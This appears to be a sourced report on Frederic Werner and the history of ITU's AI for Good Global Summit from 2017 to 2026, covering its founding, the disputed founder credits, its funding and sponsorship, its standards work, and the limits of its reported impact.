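# Frederic Werner and the AI for Good Global Summit, 2017 to 2026

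## What was the first AI for Good summit in 2017, and what was it meant to do?

The AI for Good Global Summit is a yearly meeting in Geneva about using artificial intelligence (AI) to address problems such as hunger, disease and environmental damage. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, runs it. Frederic Werner, an ITU official, now heads the summit's strategy and operations, and some accounts call him one of its creators. The first summit took place at ITU in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017, with the XPRIZE Foundation as co-organiser.

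### The two organisers

ITU dates from 1865, the age of the telegraph, and its members include states, companies and universities. Much of its work is on technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers connect. According to a rough transcript, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, said in his opening speech that mobile phones depend on ITU standards, as does video on smartphones, through the compression format H.264.

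Standards were only part of the reason a telecommunications agency took up AI. Zhao also gave a diplomatic reason. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had spoken with him by telephone for about forty minutes in February 2017 and asked for briefings on AI. Zhao added that Guterres had an advisory committee on AI in mind but preferred to wait for the summit before starting it. On its event page, *AI for Good Global Summit 2017* (2017), ITU presented itself as a neutral platform, and Zhao called the agency "well placed to guide AI innovation" towards the UN's goals. ITU's official report on the meeting, *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), makes a more technical argument: AI needs vast amounts of data, only mass digitisation produces them, and digitisation requires affordable broadband, which is ITU's core business. That is a good reason for ITU to work on connectivity but a weaker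 one for it to guide AI as a whole. Other bodies also had ambitions in AI. According to De Geyter's report for the news service Intellectual Property Watch, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Lan Xue of Tsinghua University observed on the first day that many international organisations were already active in AI and that none was dominant.

XPRIZE is a US non-profit that runs prize competitions on large technical or social problems. Vanian (2016), in *IBM To Hold $5 Million Watson Artificial Intelligence Contest*, reported that IBM announced a USD 5 million contest around Watson, its AI system, at the TED conference in Vancouver in February 2016. XPRIZE ran the contest as the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE. It usually set a single target for its contests, but in the original guidelines for this one XPRIZE (2016) invited each team to pick its own "grand challenge" and pay its own development costs. Judges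 would assess technical maturity, evidence from real use and the handling of ethical problems, among other things. When it opened registration, XPRIZE (2016) said that the top three teams would receive USD 3 million, 1 million and 500,000, with another 500,000 for milestones and special accomplishments. The final was due on the TED stage in 2020, but Spiro (2021), in *ZzappMalaria wins IBM Watson AI XPRIZE competition by helping eliminate Malaria*, reported that ZzappMalaria, a company with a mobile app for malaria control, took first place in June 2021.

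The contest and the summit shared a slogan, and Amir Banifatemi, who led the contest, also chaired the summit's programme committee. XPRIZE later wrote on ITU's news site that the two organisations had created the summit together because a dialogue on AI for good needed many participants.

### What they wanted from it

The common reference point was the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which UN member states adopted in 2015 to be met by 2030. The 17 goals and 169 targets cover subjects from poverty and hunger to education and the environment.

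ITU stated two aims for the summit in its opening-day press release, *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017). Participants would discuss how AI could help with the problems behind the SDGs and, "in parallel", look for ways to keep AI development safe and ethical and to protect against unintended consequences. Before the event, ITU had made a firmer commitment on the second aim, promising "tangible guidance" on responsible AI development in an announcement that TelecomTV published as *ITU launches global dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for good*.

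The organisers did not fully agree on who would do the work. Zhao considered dialogue between UN agencies and industry essential. Marcus Shingles, the chief executive of XPRIZE, asked the audience who was confident that government or business would solve the SDGs, looked for raised hands, and called the group "pretty wise". He put his hope in individuals, who now carried in their pockets computing power that only governments and large firms had possessed twenty years before. A UN agency that works through states and companies would have struggled to build its programme on that idea, and the working sessions went mostly to institutions.

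### Three days in Geneva

Twenty UN agencies took part as partners, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Food Programme and UNICEF. The timetable, which ITU published as *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), had twelve plenary sessions. Keynotes and panels on the first day covered the state of the technology, what might come next and a "roadmap" for cooperation. Speakers included the head of Audi, the director-general of WHO, the secretary-general of Amnesty International and several leading AI researchers.

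The second and third days covered four themes. A plenary introduced each theme, participants split into four parallel "breakthrough" groups for ninety minutes, and a rapporteur from each group reported back to everyone. The sixteen groups' topics included privacy, the future of work, smart cities, hunger, disaster relief, investment and the measurement of success. UN agencies led many of the groups. WHO led the health group, and the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development led the hunger group.

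Zhao told the closing session that more than 470 speakers and participants had attended. The official report puts the number at over 500, a third of them women. It also records 5,000 webcast connections, which Zhao described as close to 5,000 people, though one viewer can connect more than once. ITU also claimed that press coverage reached over 100 million people, but this figure probably reflects the size of the outlets' audiences rather than interest in the summit.

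ITU had asked the groups for proposals on "near-term, practical applications", but most of the proposals in the official report were for new institutions and statements of principle. The group on prosperity suggested a non-profit body that would choose AI projects by humanitarian need, find money for them and assemble the data. The investment group wanted a platform where regional governments and charities could post problems and datasets for specialists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data. Another group proposed a repository of case studies and good practice. For hunger, the report lists no specific project, only sound general advice about designing systems around the most vulnerable people and protecting their data.

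The practical examples came from the speakers, who described systems already in use or on trial:

- Paul Bunje, the chief scientist of XPRIZE, presented Global Fishing Watch, which applies simple machine learning to data from fishing vessels to work out where they have been and what they were doing there. He also cited a successful prosecution for illegal fishing in a protected area that AI had made possible, as De Geyter reported.
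- John Quinn of Pulse Lab Kampala, part of the UN's big data initiative, showed a prototype that turns speech on the radio into text in Ugandan English, Acholi and Luganda. The aim was to use broadcasts as a source of data on progress towards the SDGs.
- Antoine Blondeau of the company Sentient Technologies described a project with 6,000 hospital patients that predicted sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, thirty minutes ahead. He said this helped to prevent it in 91% of cases. The report cites no study for the figure, so it stands as a speaker's claim.

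### Cautions in the room

The discussion at the summit was more mixed than the press coverage, whose tone ITU judged "overwhelmingly positive". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spent much of his first-day talk on dangers. He warned of deliberate misuse, which he thought could become a much worse problem than malware, and of machines that pursue a badly stated purpose, which he compared to King Midas getting exactly what he had asked for. In the closing session two days later, he said he had focused on dangers because he was sure that everyone else would talk about the benefits. According to a rough transcript of that speech from ITU (2017), he also told the UN agencies not to believe everything they read in the newspapers about AI, and said that many real problems could not be solved with a lot of data and some deep learning, the method behind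 most of the recent advances. It was not clear to him, for example, that AI made up a large part of the solution to hunger, and he said that finding out might take long conversations and visits to places where people go hungry. The group on hunger had run into the same difficulty, since its questions had turned to food distribution and the politics of drought.

Peter Norvig, director of research at Google and Russell's co-author, made a related point by telephone. Borrowing a comparison from a colleague, Pat Winston, he said AI is like the raisins in raisin bread, which is mostly bread, and that sometimes the important tool is a truck or a shovel. Norvig described a project against blindness in Africa in which nurses went to villages and referred some patients to a city hospital. Many would not go, because the walk took several days and they did not believe they would get an operation. The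 team began giving patients a paper certificate promising the operation. Patients without the paper got the same treatment, but the certificate created trust, which mattered more than the high-tech part of the project.

Representatives of UN bodies and civil society asked who would benefit. Intellectual Property Watch's *Summit* recounts that Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, had visited countries where clinics lacked electricity or running water. She wondered what use an early cancer diagnosis would be where no treatment existed. Salil Shetty of Amnesty International called AI for good an amazing idea and then asked whom it was good for. Moustapha Cissé, a researcher at Facebook, suggested that the field might be working mainly on white men's problems. He gave the contrasting example of the whitefly, a cassava pest, and said that detecting it and improving yields could help some 30 million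 Ugandans. These objections show that people in the room worried at least as much about the choice of problem, and the money and staff around the software, as about the software itself.

Speakers disagreed about how soon AI would match or surpass people. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expected machines to outsmart people soon, while Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal thought human-level AI was "very, very far" away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, was the most openly sceptical. In the second plenary, according to another rough transcript in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), he doubted that "strong" AI, meaning general-purpose machine intelligence, was near. He argued that researchers had made real progress on perception but little on common sense, language or reasoning. As a rule of thumb, he said, machines might manage tasks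 that take a person less than a second of thought, if engineers could collect an enormous number of labelled examples. Russell disagreed with him on the final day and counted formal logic, which is more than two thousand years old, as one component of general AI that already existed. Marcus was describing the systems of 2017. As of late 2026, general-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

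Marcus thought that no single laboratory would achieve strong AI and that a few corporations were on course to own it, so he proposed a large public effort modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The group working on a roadmap for collaboration put "CERN for AI" on its list. Russell also wanted to keep major advances in public hands, but he was unconvinced that a big new institution was the right way to do it.

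### What the organisers promised

The "Next Steps" chapter of the official report is mostly a collection of speakers' suggestions, with no deadlines, budget or assigned tasks. One was that engineers should design AI together with social scientists instead of handing over a finished product. Lan Xue wanted a global knowledge alliance so that everyone would at least know where the technology stood. Thomas Wiegand of the Heinrich Hertz Institute thought that machine learning in communications was ready for standards, the suggestion closest to ITU's ordinary work. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington warned that any fixed set of rules would soon become outdated.

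In the closing session, Zhao gave more specific, though modest, plans. He said he would brief Guterres and share the results at the following week's forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. ITU would also devote a special issue of its new journal to AI and make AI the theme of its annual awareness day in 2018. Zhao invited everyone to return the next year. Shingles admitted that it is hard to keep going after a summit, and said that XPRIZE had money to invest. He suggested bringing the participants together again in early 2018 around an existing XPRIZE project on the future of housing, which already had USD 2.5 million from the retailer Lowe's. He also mentioned a possible prize for machine reading.

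Russell asked for working groups of researchers, charities and companies on particular problems, and for organisations to maintain what the groups built, because many successful applications of AI "evaporate" without follow-up. He said the conference would be a real success only if the agencies on the ground and the technical community kept talking afterwards. He knew from experience that such collaborations could be slow to arrange. When he worked with the treaty organisation in Vienna that monitors for secret nuclear tests, it took two years to negotiate a zero-dollar contract, even though the data were already flowing and the problem was well defined.

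## What part did Werner play in founding the summit?

ITU's staff page, AI for Good's *About us*, now credits Werner as "a co-creator" of the summit. Interviewers have sometimes gone further. Lennon (2024), in *AI is being used by the UN to save lives*, introduced him to listeners of the UN's news service as one of the founders. The news outlet GZERO Media called him "co-founder" just before the 2025 summit, in *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide*, but "co-creator" in *Empowering local communities using AI* (2026). Cartwright gives him the most credit, calling him "the driving force" in *AI for Good in a fragmented world*. Christopher Cartwright is Werner's colleague, the head of media relations for AI for Good, and the piece appeared on their employer's website.

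Werner's role is smaller in other descriptions. A TechTarget contributor profile, *Fred Werner*, calls him "instrumental in the creation" of the summit, and the notes to a 2023 podcast, IoT For All's *AI and Sustainable Development Goals*, use the same phrase. The podcast's host introduced Werner as executive producer and used the word "founders" only for his other guest, Neil Sahota, a former member of IBM's Watson team. In a first-person profile, AI Commons' *Frederic Werner*, Werner calls himself "one of the creators." None of these texts explains what he did. Several are undated, so the differences may reflect only each writer's choice of words.

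### Werner's own account

In Huawei's *To make AI truly inclusive, don’t leave it to the experts*, the interviewer, Gavin Allen, asked Werner directly how AI for Good first came about. Werner gave its premise, that AI can advance many of the SDGs, and then discussed the risks and the UN partner agencies. He named no people and gave no date or decision. TBCY's *Fred Werner, Head, Strategic Engagement at United Nations’ ITU*, the producers' summary of another podcast, covers his reasons for joining ITU and his childhood in several countries, but does not mention how AI for Good was founded.

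He told IoT For All slightly more, though his account fits the later programme better than the first meeting. He said the summit was launched in 2017 with 40 UN agencies as partners and Switzerland as co-convener, but 20 UN agencies took part that year, and the co-organiser was XPRIZE, which he left out of this introduction. He also described AI for Good as a response to having fewer than ten years left to meet the SDGs, but in June 2017 more than thirteen years remained. Werner was probably explaining why the programme mattered in 2023, and his interviewers did not press him on the history. In these interviews he claims a smaller role for himself than others give him.

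### The names on the 2017 documents

ITU put three people in charge of the first summit, as ITU's *Steering Committee* records:

- Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE.
- Reinhard Scholl, the deputy director of ITU's Standardization Bureau (TSB), the office that supports the writing of technical standards. Werner worked there too.
- Stephen Ibaraki, an investor who chaired the firm REDDS Capital.

Two other committees worked alongside them. The programme committee, under Banifatemi, included Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig. ITU was a member as an organisation and named no individual, so the list does not show which ITU staff contributed. Ibaraki chaired the outreach committee. According to ITU, his deputies were Scholl, Sahota, Elim Kay of REDDS and Frits Bussemaker of CIONET. Werner was not on that committee, although outreach was the work closest to his job in communications. Scholl was also the contact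 on ITU's official invitation to its members in April 2017.

The closing speeches follow the same pattern. In the rough transcript of ITU's *Closing Session* (2017), Marcus Shingles of XPRIZE called Scholl "instrumental to the event" and Banifatemi "critical in pulling this together". He asked for applause for Ibaraki and thanked "the three of you". He then thanked Yvonne Cooper of XPRIZE, whose team produced the exhibits and the spaces around the meeting rooms. Houlin Zhao, the head of ITU, named Banifatemi and Ibaraki and thanked ITU's staff as a group.

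Zhao did not name Werner, but that proves little, because he did not name Scholl either, and Scholl sat on the steering committee. Werner's absence from the committees is stronger evidence, because it means he had no formal role in leading the event, although a communications officer can do much of the work on a conference without sitting on a committee.

He was certainly involved by the week after the summit. On 15 June 2017 he spoke at a WSIS forum session in Geneva chaired by Ibaraki, one of the summit's three leaders. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence for good* (2017) gives his post as Senior Communications Officer in the Standardization Bureau. He explained how AI might serve the SDGs, described ITU's partnership with XPRIZE and presented the summit's outcomes. ITU evidently trusted him to speak for the event in public.

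His formal position changed within a year. ITU's *Committees* lists Scholl, Banifatemi and Werner as the steering committee for the 2018 summit. Ibaraki was no longer on it, though he stayed on the programme and outreach committees. Werner was now listed first on the outreach committee. In March 2018, when he updated delegates on preparations at another WSIS session, ITU gave his title as Head of Communications for ITU-T, its standardization sector.

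ITU was also taking over more of the organising, which left more of the work to its staff. XPRIZE had co-organised the 2017 summit, but in *2nd ‘AI for Good Global Summit’ takes action to ensure AI benefits* (2018), ITU described itself as the organiser, "with support from" XPRIZE and others. Scholl remained prominent, though, and ITU's 2018 invitation again listed him as the contact.

### Rival accounts of the idea

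The accounts that give a date all say the summit began to take shape in 2016, but they differ on who brought ITU and XPRIZE together. Most come from people who share in the credit.

One account of the summit's origins begins with XPRIZE. AI Commons, which lists the summit among its initiatives, has a web page about the 2017 event that includes an unsigned first-person text from about five years later. The writer starts with the AI prize that XPRIZE designed in 2015 and says that a meeting of XPRIZE and ITU leaders in early 2016 laid the foundation for the summit. The writer claims to have chaired the summit's "design and programming over the years", which fits Banifatemi. A second page on the site also traces the summit to a 2016 partnership between XPRIZE and ITU, and XPRIZE gave much the same date in its 2019 article for ITU's news site.

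IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good*, published in the month of the first summit, gives the other detailed account, with Ibaraki as the central figure. According to the article, he brought AI into a UN review of digital policy in July 2015 and arranged a briefing for the technology heads of UN agencies that October. He met ITU in May 2016 to discuss innovation and the importance of AI for the SDGs. He "later" introduced the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE to ITU after seeing what the two had in common. He then chaired a day of sessions at ITU's standards assembly that ended with one on AI for good, and in April 2017 he gave the opening talk at a briefing on the summit at UN headquarters in New York.

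The article is early and specific, and it matches the programme in having Ibaraki moderate the welcome session. But its author appears to be Dave O'Leary, a founding managing partner of REDDS, the investment firm that Ibaraki chaired. Ibaraki also wrote for the same outlet. The tone is promotional throughout, and O'Leary begins by claiming that the summit was "meaningfully impacting 7.2 billion" people, roughly the world's population. Ibaraki's own biography, ITU's *Stephen Ibaraki*, describes him simply as "Founder" of the summit. It reads like a text that he supplied as a speaker, so its presence on an ITU page does not show that ITU judged him to be the founder.

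The two versions are hard to reconcile. If the leaders of XPRIZE and ITU had already laid the foundation in early 2016, Ibaraki could hardly have introduced them after May. Perhaps the AI Commons writer, looking back over five years, put the meeting a few months too early. Ibaraki may also have connected ITU with the team behind the contest, while others dealt with the heads of the two organisations. A letter or minutes from 2016 would settle the question, but neither side cites any. The list of thanks in the AI Commons text names a dozen people but not Ibaraki, although he sat on the steering committee with Banifatemi and Scholl, so such lists in this field are plainly not complete records of who did what.

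In a third account, Sahota told IoT For All that he was one of the people who came up with the idea in "a little conversation" at a reception after a UN event. He did not give a date or name the event. Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Neil Sahota*, credits him with cofounding the initiative. ITU listed him among the outreach deputies of 2017 under the heading "Founders and Deputy Chairmen", but the heading does not make clear whether they had founded the summit or only the committee.

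Scholl is called a co-founder, but without an account of how he helped found the summit. GEO's *Reinhard Scholl*, a 2023 profile for an earth observation symposium, describes him as co-founder and managing director of AI for Good. A slightly later biography, IVECF's *Mr. Reinhard Scholl*, says he was managing director from 2017 to 2023. His may be the easiest of the founding claims to accept, because ITU's documents from 2017 and 2018 list him on the committees and as the contact for both invitations, though they don't show that the idea was his.

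ITU has not chosen between these people. In the longer version of AI for Good's *About us*, it traces "the spark" to its collaboration with a contest, the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, and not to any individual. Biographies on the same page describe Banifatemi as a co-founder of the AI for Good movement and Werner as a co-creator of the summit. At least five people therefore have some version of the founder's title, and these titles are not mutually exclusive.

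Two pieces of evidence connect Werner with the early work. The writer on the AI Commons site recalls "amazing planning moments" with Scholl, Werner and four others, among them Ayda Dabiri, who has been on ITU's AI for Good team since 2017. This suggests that Werner helped plan the summits, but the thanks cover five years and do not single out the first summit. On the podcast, Sahota spoke of the idea to do the initiative "with Fred and everybody else". He may have meant that Werner was in the conversation at the reception, or only that Werner then helped carry out the plan. Werner, also a guest on the podcast, did not comment on the story when he spoke next.

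This evidence, along with his appearance in June 2017 and his seat on the steering committee for the second summit, makes it fair to count Werner as part of the founding team and reasonable to call him a "co-creator". "Co-founder" is harder to defend if it means he had the idea or brought the two organisations together. None of these accounts includes a decision he made in 2016 or 2017.

### From communications officer to chief

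Werner came to ITU from communications and association work, as communications and programme director of ETIS, a telecommunications association in Brussels, and before that as head of marketing and communications at a European body for conformity assessment. His titles since the first summit show a steady rise:

| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Senior Communications Officer, Standardization Bureau | Digital Watch |
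| March 2018 | Head of Communications, ITU-T | ITU |
| 2023 | Head of Strategic Engagement, Standardization Bureau | IoT For All |
| June 2024 | Head of Strategic Engagement, ITU | Lennon |
| July 2026 | Chief of Strategic Engagement, ITU | GZERO Media |

His full title on the staff page is now Chief of the Strategic Engagement Department and AI for Good. The unit appears to have grown under him. In his undated profile for AI Commons, he wrote that he headed a "division", and his department now contains at least one division.

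Werner also has the title Chief of Strategy and Operations for AI for Good, but it is not clear when he received it. Scholl was still managing director in June 2023, when Werner was appearing as executive producer. Werner most likely became the main operational head as Scholl stepped back, in 2023 or soon after. Scholl remained involved, since IVECF lists him as programme chair of the 2024 summit.

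Werner's speaker biography for the World AI Cannes Festival has the fullest list of his duties: digital marketing and communications, membership and business development, data analysis, fundraising, community building, event design, and trials of AI tools for the bureau's own work. On membership, he wrote for AI Commons that his division's task was to create opportunities for more than 900 companies, 193 member states and over 150 universities.

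Other people were responsible for choosing the speakers and subjects in the years with a named programme lead. Banifatemi chaired the programme committee in 2017, and Scholl was programme chair in 2024. Werner was not among the eight members of the 2018 programme committee, who included Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, although he was on the steering committee by then. His documented role has been to organise the summit, find partners and money for it, and explain it to the public. ITU's biography of him lists Davos, the SXSW festival in Texas and the GITEX technology fair among the events where he regularly speaks.

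## How did a three-day conference become a year-round programme?

The 2017 meeting had produced many suggestions but very few projects. ITU changed the format for the second summit, held at its headquarters from 15 to 17 May 2018. It announced in *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for 'good' focus of Global Summit* (2018) that "breakthrough teams" would spend the whole second day on project proposals. On the third day, participants would judge whether the teams' ideas were feasible, could grow and addressed a truly global problem. ITU described the exercise as matchmaking between people with problems and people with solutions.

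The teams produced 35 proposals. ITU's *Global summit generates 35 pioneering proposals using power of artificial intelligence* (2018) lists four that used satellite imagery, fifteen on health, seven on cities and nine on trust in AI. Stuart Russell presented the satellite projects. Three would predict deforestation, track livestock to reduce cattle raiding and make insurance available to small farmers. The fourth was a permanent service for analysing satellite data, on which other projects could build. Digital Watch's *Ideas for impact* (2018) reports that Russell said there were many laudable pilot projects but a gap after the pilot stage, a worry he had also raised in 2017.

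ITU announced no budgets for the 35 proposals. In *2020 AI for Good Global Summit to scale AI-powered problem solving*, it credited the 2018 and 2019 summits with "numerous" projects but named three: two groups preparing technical standards, and AI Commons, a framework for sharing data and tools. After the third summit, ITU (2019) still described the "leap" from AI's promise to global impact as something participants planned to make.

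### Online all year

ITU planned a five-day summit with over 100 speakers for May 2020. At the end of February, the Swiss government banned events of more than 1,000 people because of COVID-19. On 10 March, ITU postponed the summit to September, still intending to hold it in Geneva (ITU, 2020). By mid-May it had dropped the plan to meet in Geneva. NGI's *AI for Good Global Summit 2020* (2020) listed a "year-long virtual event" running from 15 May to the end of December. The September dates became ten days of free online sessions, which ITU described in *Ready for AI for Good Breakthrough Days?* (2020). Nine finalists presented projects on gender equality, food security and pandemics.

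The emergency arrangement soon became the programme's normal format. ITU's *Action-oriented community building*, an unsigned article from about 2021, said, "Five years on, AI for Good is no longer a summit." It also reported that participation from developing countries had more than doubled, which is plausible because online sessions require no flight, hotel or visa.

In February 2022, ITU launched the Neural Network, an online community platform that is mainly a matching service. Members describe their interests and needs, and the software suggests people, recordings and events. According to ITU's *Artificial intelligence turbo-charges AI for Good* (2022), the platform could, for example, match a problem with an expert, a dataset with an algorithm, or a project with funding or computing power. By then ITU was calling AI for Good "all year, always online", and the programme had weekly live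 sessions and over 1,000 hours of recordings.

The platform had over 15,000 members in 2023, according to eTrade for all's *ITU's "AI for Good" showcases AI with positive, global impact*. By March 2026 it had over 55,000, according to ITU's report to its governing Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). These two figures are comparable, but others are not. The article from about 2021 claimed a "60,000-strong community" before the platform existed, so it must have counted a wider audience, and AI for Good's website lists 37,000 "active contributors". None of these figures measures how many matches led to a working project.

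### Back in Geneva

The summit returned to Geneva in July 2023 for its first in-person meeting since 2019. It lasted two days at the CICG conference centre, while the online programme continued. ITU's *Media invited to UN event showcasing AI and robotics* (2023) advertised over 40 robots and a press conference where nine humanoid robots and their makers would take questions. By 2025 the summit had moved to Palexpo, a much larger exhibition hall, and lasted four days.

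| Edition | Form | Attendance | UN partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | ITU headquarters, 3 days | about 500 | 20 |
| May 2018 | ITU headquarters, 3 days | 700 | 32 |
| May 2019 | Geneva, 4 days | over 2,000 | 34 |
| 2020 to 2022 | Online all year | no comparable count | 37, rising to 40 |
| July 2023 | CICG, 2 days | over 3,000 | over 40 |
| May 2024 | Geneva, 2 days | – | – |
| July 2025 | Palexpo, 4 days | over 11,000, with WSIS event | over 50 |
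| July 2026 | Palexpo, 4 days | over 12,000, with WSIS Forum | over 50 |

The attendance figures do not all measure the same thing. The 2018 figure comes from PTC (2019). For 2019, PTC gives 2,500, while ITU's *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019) gives "more than 2,000". For 2023, Down To Earth's *Several robots appeared as panelists at the UN-driven AI for Good summit* reported over 3,000 people on site.

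The jump to 11,000 is the most misleading because ITU (2025) counted the summit together with the WSIS event held the same week and gave no separate figure for either. It did the same the next year in *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The 2026 total may also include people who came for a two-day UN meeting on AI governance at the start of the week. The summit has certainly grown since 2023, but these figures cannot show by how much.

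ITU's numbering of the summits has also changed. In early 2020 it called that year's summit the fourth edition, but in *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) it called the 2026 summit the seventh. The later number is right only if the three online years don't count. AI for Good had been described as "no longer a summit", but it had evidently become one again.

### Who organises it and who pays

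XPRIZE's role faded over several years. It was co-organiser in 2017 and one of several partners in 2018. ITU named it as co-organiser again for 2020 and still listed it as an organiser that September. The February 2022 announcement of the Neural Network did not mention XPRIZE, and neither does AI for Good's current description of itself. ITU gave no reason in these announcements. XPRIZE's role may have ended because the AI contest that had brought the two organisations together finished in June 2021.

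Switzerland, meanwhile, became more prominent. It was not a co-convener in 2017, but the plan for May 2020 listed it as a partner and "diamond" sponsor, and by September 2020 ITU was calling it co-convener, a title it has kept. As co-convener, the Swiss government lends its name and support, while ITU organises the summit.

It also pays. ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists every cash contribution, and the entries marked for the 2025 summit add up to about CHF 2.6 million, roughly half of ITU's sponsorship income that year. The largest were:

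- The Swiss foreign ministry, CHF 260,000
- DLA Piper, a law firm, 250,000
- China Telecom, 187,500
- The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates, 187,500
- Microsoft, 180,000

Governments provided only about a tenth of the total. Contributors listed under China gave about CHF 760,000 and those under the United States about CHF 740,000. That balance is convenient for a UN agency that presents itself as neutral, but most of the summit's sponsorship comes from organisations with an interest in how the world uses and regulates AI. The list leaves out the staff time and other costs that ITU covers from its own budget, so it does not show the summit's full cost.

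ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* offered packages from CHF 5,000 to CHF 200,000. The most expensive included four live online sessions on a topic of the sponsor's choice, an interview with a television journalist, and a place for the sponsor's white paper in a newsletter with some 70,000 subscribers. ITU listed "Align your brand with the UN & the SDGs" and "Boost credibility to stand out from competitors" among the advantages. A company could therefore buy speaking time and the benefit of the UN's reputation on a platform meant to judge which uses of AI are good. Sponsored sessions can still be worthwhile, but a viewer would need to know which ones were paid for.

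Sponsorship prices have probably risen since 2023, when a gold package cost CHF 75,000 and ITU members got a 25% discount. South Korea's science ministry paid CHF 112,500 for a gold sponsorship in 2025. If the discount still applied, the full price had doubled to CHF 150,000.

In 2026 ITU also began charging visitors. Entry remains free for member states, UN agencies, civil society organisations and people under 18, and ITU's member companies and universities get a discount. In March 2026 ITU told its Council that it had requested additional public funding for its AI work, as it had the year before.

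### From a discussion to a standard

Much of what ITU counts as the summit's lasting output comes from focus groups. These groups are temporary and open to people from outside ITU's membership, but they cannot adopt standards themselves. In his late 2023 interview with Huawei, Werner said a group first works out which standards exist, which are missing and where they overlap, and collects promising uses of the technology. Its findings then go into ITU's regular standards process, where members negotiate the text. Companies and governments can generally choose whether to use the resulting standard.

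The health group grew out of the 2018 summit, where participants discussed a platform that would collect examples of AI in healthcare and identify the data formats needed to spread them. It would be open to anyone interested and supported by ITU and WHO. The two agencies then set up a focus group on AI for Health, whose tasks included testing. Werner said that a hospital manager may have hundreds of AI applications to choose from and no common way to compare them. He said the group had created a system for testing how well the algorithms perform, so that buyers could make informed decisions.

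That would be useful, especially for health services without the staff to run their own trials. But it only tests whether an application works, and patients benefit only if hospitals use it and act on what they learn. The work later continued as a Global Initiative on AI for Health. ITU (2025) reported in November that the initiative had "restructured" and adopted a roadmap for promoting standardised guidelines. More than seven years after the first discussion, ITU was still describing plans and cited no finished health standard.

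Work on machine learning for 5G mobile networks, which is much closer to ITU's ordinary business, got further. A focus group that started after the 2017 summit did the preparatory work for a standard called Y.3172. The standard sets out a "pipeline", a common sequence of steps for taking data from a network, passing it through a model and applying the result. ITU now uses it to train people in developing countries, according to its *AI for Good Lab Concept Note* (2026).

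ITU told its Council that it had over 470 AI standards and related publications "in development or published". That figure includes unfinished work and many items from ITU's permanent study groups, on subjects such as network management and video coding, so it doesn't measure the summit's output. New groups are still being started. At the 2026 summit, ITU announced one on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The group will work on digital identity and on accountability for the agents' behaviour.

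### Start-ups, courses and a laboratory

Three programmes now occupy much of the year between summits.

The Innovation Factory, which began in 2020, is a competition in which start-ups present AI products meant to serve the SDGs. The final is at the summit, and some entrants also get help growing their business. AI for Good (2026) reported that more than 1,000 start-ups from over 80 countries had taken part. The number that survived and the number of people using their products would be better measures of the programme's value.

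The AI Skills Coalition had over 70 partner organisations and nearly 200 online courses in 13 languages by early 2026, Cartwright wrote. ITU aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025, with an emphasis on developing countries. In its March 2026 report to the Council, ITU described the coalition's plans but did not say whether it had reached the target. The plans include training for teachers and AI clubs for pupils aged 10 to 18 in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. In 2025 Google gave CHF 786,136 for work under the coalition and Giga, a school internet project that ITU runs with UNICEF. That was three times the largest contribution to the summit.

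The AI for Good Lab is the newest of the three. ITU announced it at the July 2026 summit and described it in *AI ambition to action*. Through the Lab, ITU helps governments by assessing how ready their countries are to use AI, training people, and providing a "sandbox", a shared set of computing power, data and software for trying out ideas. It had already run sandbox projects with ten countries, including Cameroon, Nepal, Peru and Zambia.

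A country that wants a Lab writes to ITU and agrees on a budget. ITU supplies credits for computing power. The country is expected to contribute money to the project and pay for its events, any equipment, and the travel and working time of ITU staff. The planned schedule runs for ten months, with a public showcase in the ninth. The Lab is meant for low- and middle-income countries, but these costs could exclude the poorest of them unless a donor pays.

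### Activity and results

Werner has answered the charge that the programme is mostly talk. "I like to think we're more of just a talking shop," he told Huawei, where the published "more of" is evidently an error for "more than". He mentioned about 150 online events a year, the knowledge people share at them, and the focus groups, which he called building blocks. At the 2025 summit he told the podcast host Sanjay Puri that AI for Good was "more than a summit", as Mukherjee reported.

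The focus groups support Werner's case, since at least one led to a standard that ITU uses. He gave a weaker answer when Huawei's interviewer asked which positive outcomes AI for Good had already achieved. He replied that AI can detect skin cancer with a mobile phone, tailor lessons where one teacher has a hundred pupils, and combine satellite images with other data to predict disasters or improve harvests. He did not say that AI for Good had brought any of these about, or how many patients, pupils or farmers had benefited.

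ITU's report to its Council in March 2026 has the same gap. It is long and detailed, but nearly all its numbers measure activity: members, courses, countries and publications. Some of the projects it describes are practical, such as an AI-assisted map that shows where people in 33 countries live beyond the reach of mobile phone warnings. Governments could use the map to decide where to build masts, and the better warnings might save lives, but ITU reported no such effect. It also gave no figures on harvests or income for an AI advisory service for small farmers in Lesotho.

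ITU presents two reports as flagship publications, but neither can replace an outside evaluation. ITU produced one, an overview of AI for Good's first years, with the United Nations University, which is also part of the UN system. It prepared the other, the *AI for Good Impact Report*, with the consultancy Deloitte, which also paid CHF 130,000 to sponsor the 2025 summit. Despite its title, the Deloitte report covers AI's impact on work, education, health and the environment, not the impact of ITU's programme.

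In 2025 ITU also reviewed more than 100 of its AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or close. It listed strategic priority, potential to grow, risk, funding and the resources required as criteria, but not measured benefit to the people an activity was meant to help.

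## What does Werner say the summit is for, and how has its focus changed?

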